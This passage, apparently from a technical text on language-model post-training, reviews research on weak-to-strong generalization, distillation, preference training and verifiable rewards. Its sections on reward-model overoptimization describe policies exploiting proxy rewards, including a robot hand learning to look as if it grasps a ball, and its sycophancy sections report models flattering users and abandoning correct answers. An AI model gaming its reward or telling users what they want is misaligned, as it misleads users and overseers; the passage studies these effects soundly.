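In the experiments described so far, the demonstrator was at least as able as the model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) reversed this, because people may one day have to supervise models more able than they are. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger base model from the GPT-4 family, the student, on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. They measured how much of the gap between the small model and this comparison model the student closed. If the small model scores 60%, the comparison model 90% and the student 75%, the student has closed half the gap.

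The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language-understanding datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the two models were close in size and almost nothing when the supervisor was very small. In reward modelling for a chatbot, they usually recovered about 10%.

These gains arise because the student copies its supervisor imperfectly. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student would reproduce its supervisor's labels perfectly and recover nothing. In the reward-modelling task, when the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones. To discourage such copying, the researchers added a term to the training loss that favours the student's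 own confident predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two models were close in size, the added term did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically. Under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The paper also warns against training for too long and finds that a poor supervisor limits how well the student can perform.

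The experiments don't show a model going beyond what people can do. The large models had pretrained on text by people who could do these tasks, so the weak labels only had to bring out an ability that was already there. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this. They also expect human errors to be easier for a future model to copy than a small model's errors, since human behaviour is common in its pretraining text.

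Chess gives a cleaner test, because the strength of the players in the training data can be capped. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters from scratch on the moves of online games, written out as text. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data didn't include the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths.

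The result depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model samples. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move with the probability it learned in training, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect copy at this setting can't beat its best demonstrator on average. Near 0, the model almost always plays the move it considers most probable, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. On the related Elo scale, a player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95% of the available game points.

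A vote can do this even with very poor players. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and a player deliberately picks the best one 10% of the time and otherwise moves at random. The best move then comes up 13% of the time and every other move 3%, so a perfect copy that always plays the most probable move always plays the best one. Real players share many of their mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Zhang and colleagues found that most of it came from a small share of positions, probably those where weak players blunder in different ways.

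The model trained on games up to 1500 did not pass 1500 at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training data. It is also possible that a network of this size, which has to work out the position from the list of moves, levels off near 1500 whatever it trains on. The experiment shows that a model trained by imitation can beat its best demonstrator, but 1500 is well within the range of human players.

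### Changing the rules after training

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared imitation by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts both text and images.

In the first task, the model sees four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the model was told this in the prompt. For a king, a ten and two twos, a correct answer is 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 under the training rule and 13 + 10 + 2 ÷ 2 under the test rule. In the second task, following directions through a city, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The table gives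 the share of hands solved in the card game and the share of correct steps in navigation, both under the changed rules.

| Task | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Imitation made the model worse on every task. All the demonstrations used the same rule, so the model could match them while ignoring the rule in the prompt. In navigation, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, probably because the model kept giving compass directions. A model that had only become worse at navigating would still be right fairly often. Reinforcement learning also trained on a single rule but didn't have this effect.

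The title is stronger than these results support. The comparison covers one model and two kinds of task, and after reinforcement learning the model still failed 85% of the card hands under the new rule. The two methods also gave the model different information. In reinforcement learning, the checker returned text about each attempt as well as a reward, and the model could then revise its answer. Chu and colleagues also ran imitation before reinforcement learning, which they found necessary to stabilize the model's output format. Their result therefore compares adding reinforcement learning after initial imitation with adding more imitation.

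*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the generalization gap to data and proposes to close it by filtering the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning already does some filtering, because the model learns little from problems it always solves or always fails. Gekhman and colleagues got their best results by training on facts that the model got right only some of the time, which suggests that imitation may benefit from the same selection. The 2026 paper also notes that fairly small models can learn to reason better by imitating a stronger model than through reinforcement learning.

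### Learning to reason from a stronger model

By 2025, developers had models that could write long solutions to hard problems, and they used these solutions, called reasoning traces, as demonstrations. *s1* (2025) selected 1,000 samples from a pool of 59,000, and *LIMO* (2025) applied LIMA's idea to reasoning. In both cases, fine-tuning on about a thousand traces raised scores in mathematics. A confident tone doesn't raise scores on a mathematics test, so the objection to LIMA's crowd workers doesn't apply here. The superficial alignment hypothesis may still partly explain the gains, if the base models had already learned most of the mathematics and the traces taught them to work through a problem at length.

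Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 do better when they reason for longer. The *s1* model, which was trained on demonstrations, appeared to do the same when its response length was controlled, either by cutting the reasoning off at a limit or by adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that this pattern came mostly from the cutting. Accuracy rises with the limit because a low limit stops the model before it has finished. Models that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning can exceed their earlier peak performance by using more computation, whereas lowering the limit only reduces the performance a model already had.

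Distillation's clearest advantage is that it takes less compute and training time. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared distillation, here ordinary imitation of a stronger model's solutions, with reinforcement learning on a model that had not been fine-tuned. Reinforcement learning typically took several times as many GPUs and as much training time, and sometimes tens of times as much. The paper cautions that the numbers of training samples aren't directly comparable. It also notes that distillation can keep improving with more data, citing a case with 800,000 examples.

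On-policy distillation, the version used in the 2026 recipes, also appears to need much less computation than reinforcement learning. Verma cites a report by Alibaba's Qwen team that it reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth as much. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) attributes the efficiency to the teacher providing a signal at every token.

The saving may come from the student needing fewer updates and writing shorter responses, since the updates themselves take no less compute. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) counts two forward passes and one backward pass per update for both GRPO and on-policy distillation. A forward pass computes the probabilities, and a backward pass computes how to change the weights. Distillation takes slightly more compute per update if the teacher is larger than the student. The paper's own method, which also uses a teacher,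 trained a 4-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. After an early stage, each training step took less time than a step of ordinary reinforcement learning, because the student had picked up the teacher's more concise reasoning.

That teacher was trained with GRPO, and comparisons that start with a finished teacher leave out the compute used to train it. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 100 units of compute for either the teacher or a student, and distillation takes 10. Training one student through a teacher then takes 110 units, compared with 100 for training it directly. Training five students takes 150 units with a shared teacher and 500 without one. Distillation therefore saves compute for a developer who needs many models or can use someone else's teacher.

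Distillation also limits the student by its teacher's ability instead of human ability, so a student can learn to solve problems that none of its developers could solve, provided its teacher can. Gudibande and colleagues expected copies to be roughly bounded by the model they copy, and the distillation results here are consistent with that as a rule of thumb. The chess models did surpass the players they learned from, but only by making better use of moves those players already made.

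## Experiments with preference rewards

The early experiments with comparisons took on tasks where demonstrations were missing or mediocre.

### A backflip and better summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. People can't easily demonstrate a backflip by controlling a robot's joints, and the researchers didn't see how to write a reward formula for one. They had people watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better clip. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model to these choices. The robot trained on rewards from the current version of that model and supplied new clips as it improved. In tests on standard robotics tasks, contractors took three to five seconds per choice, so the 700 choices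 for a task took 35 to 58 minutes. People saw less than 1% of what the robot did.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They fine-tuned models on Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, collected comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and optimised against it with PPO and a KL penalty. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, people would choose the small model's summary over the large one's about 67% of the time.

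The preference-trained model therefore beat its demonstrators, which a model that closely imitates them can't do with a single sample. The human summaries were a modest standard, though. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the top mark to 23% of them, 20% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, and 45% of those from the preference-trained model of the same size.

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to general instructions. It outperformed the much larger GPT-3, but GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so the difference combines the gains from imitation and from comparisons. The summary experiment separates these two gains, because both kinds of model had trained on the same demonstrations.

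The gains also depended on careful labelling. In an earlier summarisation experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred summaries that copied sentences from the text, and they often disagreed with the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

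### A model in place of the judges

Finding the point where further training starts to do harm requires measuring true quality many times along the way, which takes a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead treated a model's scores as the true quality. This "gold model" was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which had learned from human comparisons. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher.

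"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used 90,000 labels from a "gold" reward model to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. It then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If the starting policy's average gold score is 0, these formulas fit the curves:

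best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α determines the gain from optimisation, and β determines how fast that gain erodes. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000 (a KL divergence of about 10). The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the starting policy.

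The formulas also show how much gain is lost by stopping at the wrong distance. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If u is the distance divided by the distance at the peak, the gain as a share of the highest gain is u(2 − u) for best-of-n and u(1 − log u) for reinforcement learning, whatever the values of α and β. The table gives these shares.

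| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

At 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, reinforcement learning has lost everything it gained, and best-of-n has made the responses much worse than they were before optimisation.

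Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The highest gain is β times the distance at the peak, or βe^(α/β − 1). With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the highest gain by 32%.

More data helped too, and Aouad and colleagues later proposed their law for this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change it.

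Gao and colleagues also tried a policy with 6 billion parameters. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

A synthetic judge makes thousands of measurements affordable, but it doesn't reproduce all the problems of human judgment. The gold model gives the same verdict every time, whereas people get tired and can be inconsistent. The proxies are GPT-3 models like the gold model, so they may share some of its errors, which would make them look more reliable than they would be with human judges. Most importantly, people sometimes choose a response that only looks like what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand, trained on human comparisons,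 that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. An experiment with a gold model can't detect this kind of failure, because the gold model is right by definition, and a response that exploits its flaws counts as a real improvement.

### Longer answers and agreeable ones

Length is the simplest feature that people may reward by mistake. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit its effect by using only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, but their policies still learned to write longer summaries within that range. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the advantage of preference training over imitation. After the researchers corrected for length, the rate at which people preferred the model's summaries to the human ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so part of the length effect may be real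 quality. Gao and colleagues set no such limit on length, and their optimised policies wrote very long answers even where short ones would have been better.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong, is harder to correct for. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. OpenAI also blamed preference signals for a flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. But the bias in the data seems modest. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which covers three preference datasets, the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, though ties were common, and the widest margins often occurred where the user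 was right.

Optimisation can turn a modest bias in the reward into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a user states something false, the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and agreeing responses score 1 point higher than corrections. At an optimisation strength of 1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.72, so the model agrees 40% of the time. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, the same bias raises the rate to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that there is little sycophancy to amplify in a model that gives the correct answer high probability whatever the user thinks.

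They also show that how often people choose agreement isn't enough to predict the direction of the change. Suppose agreement wins 60% of its comparisons against each of nine corrections, but only 1% against a tenth, excellent correction. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall. But Bradley-Terry scores depend on log-odds, and the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins. Corrections score about 0.09 higher on average, so light optimisation makes the model slightly less sycophantic.

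To test whether reward models score agreement with a user's error above correction, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

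They then applied best-of-n sampling to a model fine-tuned by imitation. As n grew, the model agreed with the user's error more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Although the reward favoured correction on most prompts, a model trained further with PPO was more sycophantic across the whole set than the imitation model. The experiment supports their mechanism, but it doesn't show that sycophancy begins with preference training.

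### Whether preference training is the source

Three studies from the second half of 2026 compared models at successive stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three small open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after every stage. It tested whether each model gives up a right answer when the user argues with it, agrees with opinions the user has stated, and protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses from the base model, the model after imitation and the model after preference training.

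| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with an opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects self-image | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. In every case, the model had already reached at least 92% of its preference-trained score after imitation. The largest late increase came during the verifiable-reward training that followed, when OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for sycophancy in the demonstrations, which were 7 to 43 times as numerous as the preference examples.

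They acknowledge a gap in that conclusion. Models from leading developers wrote many of those demonstrations, and those models had already gone through preference training. The imitation stage may therefore have passed on sycophancy that preference training had produced in those models.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from partly because the word covers two behaviours. They gave 13 checkpoints multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of each answer with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B" in the prompt. A claim changes the answer only if its effect is larger than the model's initial lead for its own choice. Every base model shifted towards the claimed answer, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than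 from a stranger who is usually wrong. Fine-tuning mostly kept this ranking of sources and made the initial leads 2 to 20 times as large. A fine-tuned model may therefore change its answer less often without giving the user's claim any less weight.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, base models mostly kept it, but the released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely and 6% to 52% of those they had held most firmly. This tendency to give in was already present after imitation. It grew at each later stage in the OLMo 2 models, but in Tülu 3 the imitation checkpoint gave in most often and DPO reduced the rate.

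Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models gave up right answers more often than fine-tuned ones. The two studies probably differ because they applied different kinds of pressure. Yang and colleagues escalated their rebuttals from a simple objection to arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues used an objection that contained no argument.

In one case, preference training clearly increased sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked each model 1,000 questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 different ways. OLMo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after imitation and 32% after DPO. But of the roughly 260,000 pairs in its preference data, only 11 contain a user correcting a fact, and none of those show the assistant wrongly giving in.

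Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that had written the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. The reward implied by DPO is a log-ratio of probabilities, so training on these pairs rewards text for being more like Qwen3-32B's and less like Qwen3-0.6B's. The student therefore picks up the larger model's other habits along with its quality. It gave in 35% of the time when trained only on these pairs, and 0.6% of the time when the chosen and rejected responses were swapped.

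Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Imitating only the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect came from the contrast with the rejected ones. People hadn't made these choices, so the effect didn't come from a human taste for flattery.

Yang and colleagues tested the same two OLMo 3 checkpoints and found that the rate of giving in rose by only 3.3 points. They applied stronger pressure, under which the model already gave in 60% of the time before DPO, and this may have hidden the increase that Blank and colleagues saw under milder pressure. All three studies found that DPO made Tülu 3 give in less during conversation, with reductions ranging from slight to several points. Tülu 3's developers had drawn the chosen and rejected responses from a varied pool of models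 instead of one strong model and one weak one. When Blank and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on the Qwen pairs, it gave in more than twice as often. The effect of preference training on sycophancy therefore depends on how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones, which developers can change.

### How well the remedies work

Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. Such an ensemble helps where data are scarce, because the models then tend to disagree. In the earlier wine stain example, a reward model wrongly gave the bleach answer a score of 3, and training at strength 2 brought the true value down to −0.69. If three reward models instead give that answer 3, 1 and −1 and agree on everything else, training at strength 2 gives a true value of 0.77 using their average score and 0.83 using the lowest. Aouad and colleagues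 cite several studies in which ensembles or deliberately pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation.

If all three models give the bleach answer a score of 3, the ensemble changes nothing. The models are likely to share errors that come from the labellers, because they all learn from the same choices. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models of different designs favoured agreement on similar shares of prompts, so combining them would probably not remove sycophancy. Disagreement between the models is also a crude measure of their uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues used it to decide which clips to show people, and on some tasks this gave worse results.

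If the fitted curves are right, stopping early loses little of the gain. According to the table of gains, stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses 9% of the gain with best-of-n and 5% with reinforcement learning, while continuing to four times the ideal loses 100% and 39%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore err on the early side. But the proxy score doesn't show where the peak is, so the developer needs some fresh human judgements during training to find it. A KL penalty doesn't remove this need, because in the experiments by Gao and colleagues it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score.

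Researchers can also use fresh judgements to train a new reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, every round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd log k more than a single round gains over the same distance. At the distance where a single round's gain would peak, four rounds give 2.4 times the gain. The estimate, which the researchers didn't test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It gives one reason for the repeated rounds in the recipes of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

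DPO over-optimises in practice too. Aouad and colleagues cite later work by Rafailov and colleagues, who found that the performance of directly optimised models rises and then falls as they move away from the starting policy. Sycophancy also spread from teacher to student under methods other than DPO. Blank and colleagues tried six others that train on preferred and rejected responses, and each made the student at least as sycophantic as DPO did.

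Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy for sycophancy alone, subtracting a penalty from the score of every response that agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement at its starting level. In the example where the model went from agreeing 20% of the time to 40%, the penalty is 1 point, equal to the scoring advantage of agreeing. They didn't train a model this way, but they cite an experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The method requires a program that detects agreement with false claims, and the policy can also learn to exploit that program's mistakes during training.

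Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3 by removing up to 60,000 of the preference pairs that seemed to contribute most to it. The rate of sycophancy barely changed, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses removed the behaviour, but it also trained the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers.

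## Experiments on how much ability verifiable rewards add

Training with verifiable rewards usually raises benchmark accuracy. The effect is easy to measure because a benchmark usually scores answers the way the checker does in training. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before or has become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

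### Reinforcement learning on a base model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known test because DeepSeek left out the imitation stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*, explains that the developers did this because they suspected that human solutions limit what a model explores, partly because people often omit the steps where they check and reconsider their work.

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and prompted it to write its reasoning and then its answer, with no advice on how to reason. At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and GRPO updated the weights. The model wrote about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek reports that this training used 101,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $202,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, not counting the pretraining of the base model.

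The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It included multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, on which a random guess is correct 12.5% to 25% of the time. It didn't use a reward model because it had found that policies learn to exploit reward models in large-scale training.

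Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a test of 30 problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% when measured on single answers. Taking the most common answer from several samples gave 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to about 90%.

The responses also grew longer throughout training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy that the model developed on its own. "Wait" was rare until late in training and spiked after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The longer limit, as well as the reward, may therefore have contributed to the reflective style.

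R1-Zero shows that developers can leave demonstrations out of fine-tuning, but its base model had already seen many in pretraining. DeepSeek writes that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It says this exposure let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. That explanation fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ability more reliable.

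### Why R1 trained on demonstrations again

R1-Zero's reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model did poorly on tasks without a checker. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, compared with 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3, the chat model DeepSeek trained from the same base.

For R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and trained it in four stages. The table gives the scores reported in *DeepSeek-R1* after each stage. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's responses to open-ended requests over a reference model's.

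| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after a few thousand demonstrations | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After 800,000 demonstrations | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1, after mixed reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

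DeepSeek made the first demonstrations mostly by sampling several solutions per problem from R1-Zero and keeping those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it made this set mainly for product reasons. The 800,000 demonstrations for the later stage included about 600,000 reasoning samples that the partly trained model had generated. People therefore contributed more to the style and checking of the demonstrations than to the mathematics.

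These demonstrations left R1 19 points behind R1-Zero on the AIME at the start of its reinforcement learning. It caught up on the AIME but never on GPQA. On the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and the final R1 78.8%. Comparing these stages isn't a controlled experiment, since the length and data of training also differed, but the scores fit DeepSeek's suspicion that imitation narrows what a model later discovers.

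### Smaller gains elsewhere

The Tülu 3 team measured a much smaller effect in 2024. After imitation and direct preference optimisation, training its 8-billion-parameter model with verifiable rewards raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, and from 81.1% to 82.4% on IF-Eval. The preference training before it had added 8 to 11 points on each test. The team trained on the same kinds of problems as those in the tests, so the gains are close to the best case for transfer.

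The two results differ for several reasons that the experiments don't separate. R1-Zero started from a much larger model, had not already made the easy gains through fine-tuning, and could write very long responses. The size of the starting model probably matters a good deal. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning without demonstrations, it reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size trained to imitate R1's solutions, without reinforcement learning, reached 72.6%. The smaller model apparently could learn things from examples that it could not find by trial and error.

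### Comparing one attempt with a thousand

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training adds ability by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, which barely distinguishes a model that gets a problem right once in a hundred tries from one that never does. Pass@k for a large k indicates which problems the model can solve at all.

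Researchers can estimate pass@k for different values of k from the same n responses. If c of the responses are correct, the chance that a random k of them include a correct one is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if two of eight attempts at the baker problem reach the correct answer, 73, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

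A trained model can have a higher pass@k than its base model at k = 1 and a lower one at a larger k. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and the base model solves each of them 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 50% on 80 of the problems but lowers it on the other 20. The table gives pass@k if the rate on those 20 falls to zero, and if it falls to 1 in 1,000.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained, 20 problems never solved | Trained, 20 problems solved once in 1,000 |
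|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 75.0% | 75.1% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| 1,024 | 100.0% | 80.0% | 92.8% |

The curves for the model before and after training cross at 16 attempts. Training quadrupled single-attempt accuracy but made the model much less likely to solve some problems. The curves would cross in much the same way whether the model had lost the ability to solve those problems or now solved them only rarely.

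Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most of their mathematics comparisons used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters or Llama 3.1 8B, before and after GRPO. The trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In programming, one model solved 23 of 50 problems before training and 20 after, including one it had missed before.

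One possible explanation for the narrowing is that reinforcement learning makes a model's responses more alike. Raising the sampling temperature until the two models' responses were equally varied helped the trained model a little, but it still fell behind. Sampling 32 responses per problem in training instead of 8 also helped slightly. Adding a KL penalty worsened performance at large k.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger teacher can extend what a model can solve, whereas current reinforcement learning sharpens abilities it already has.

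### What a rare success proves

Pass@k gives full credit for a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues used 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. That many random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but a model that writes nonsense and ends with a plausible number can still get credit for many problems this way.

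Yue and colleagues tried to correct for this by dropping the AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right without any reasoning. That left 18 of 30 problems, and the curves had a similar shape. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems, those that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the seven it solved, and one other was too ambiguous to classify. The trained model had sound solutions to four of the six it solved.

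Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took this objection further in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that pass@k should count a response only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By that measure, they found that trained models do better than their base models, which reverses the earlier finding. But guessing can't account for the programming results, because a guess has almost no chance of passing a full set of unit tests.

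The last point on the curve is also subject to random variation, because Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k they plotted, so a single correct response is enough for a problem to count as solved. A problem that a model solves on average once in 200 attempts has a 47% chance of appearing solved in a run of 128. A gap of one or two problems out of the 30 on AIME therefore means little, though gaps that recur across many models and benchmarks are harder to dismiss.

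In their own comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, the base model didn't always overtake the trained models as the number of attempts grew. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the base model solved 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts each, and the six trained models solved between 96.4% and 97.4%. On the harder Omni-MATH, three of the six solved slightly more problems than the base model and three solved slightly fewer. At this stage of training, the models' single-attempt accuracy on Omni-MATH had risen by 14 to 18 points, but the share of problems they could solve within 256 attempts had barely changed.

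The experiments support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's abstract. Reinforcement learning mostly made the models solve problems they could already solve more often, and any addition to the set of problems they could solve was too small to detect. The evidence that training shrinks this set is weaker, and part of it depends on how long the researchers trained the models.

### Longer training and harder problems

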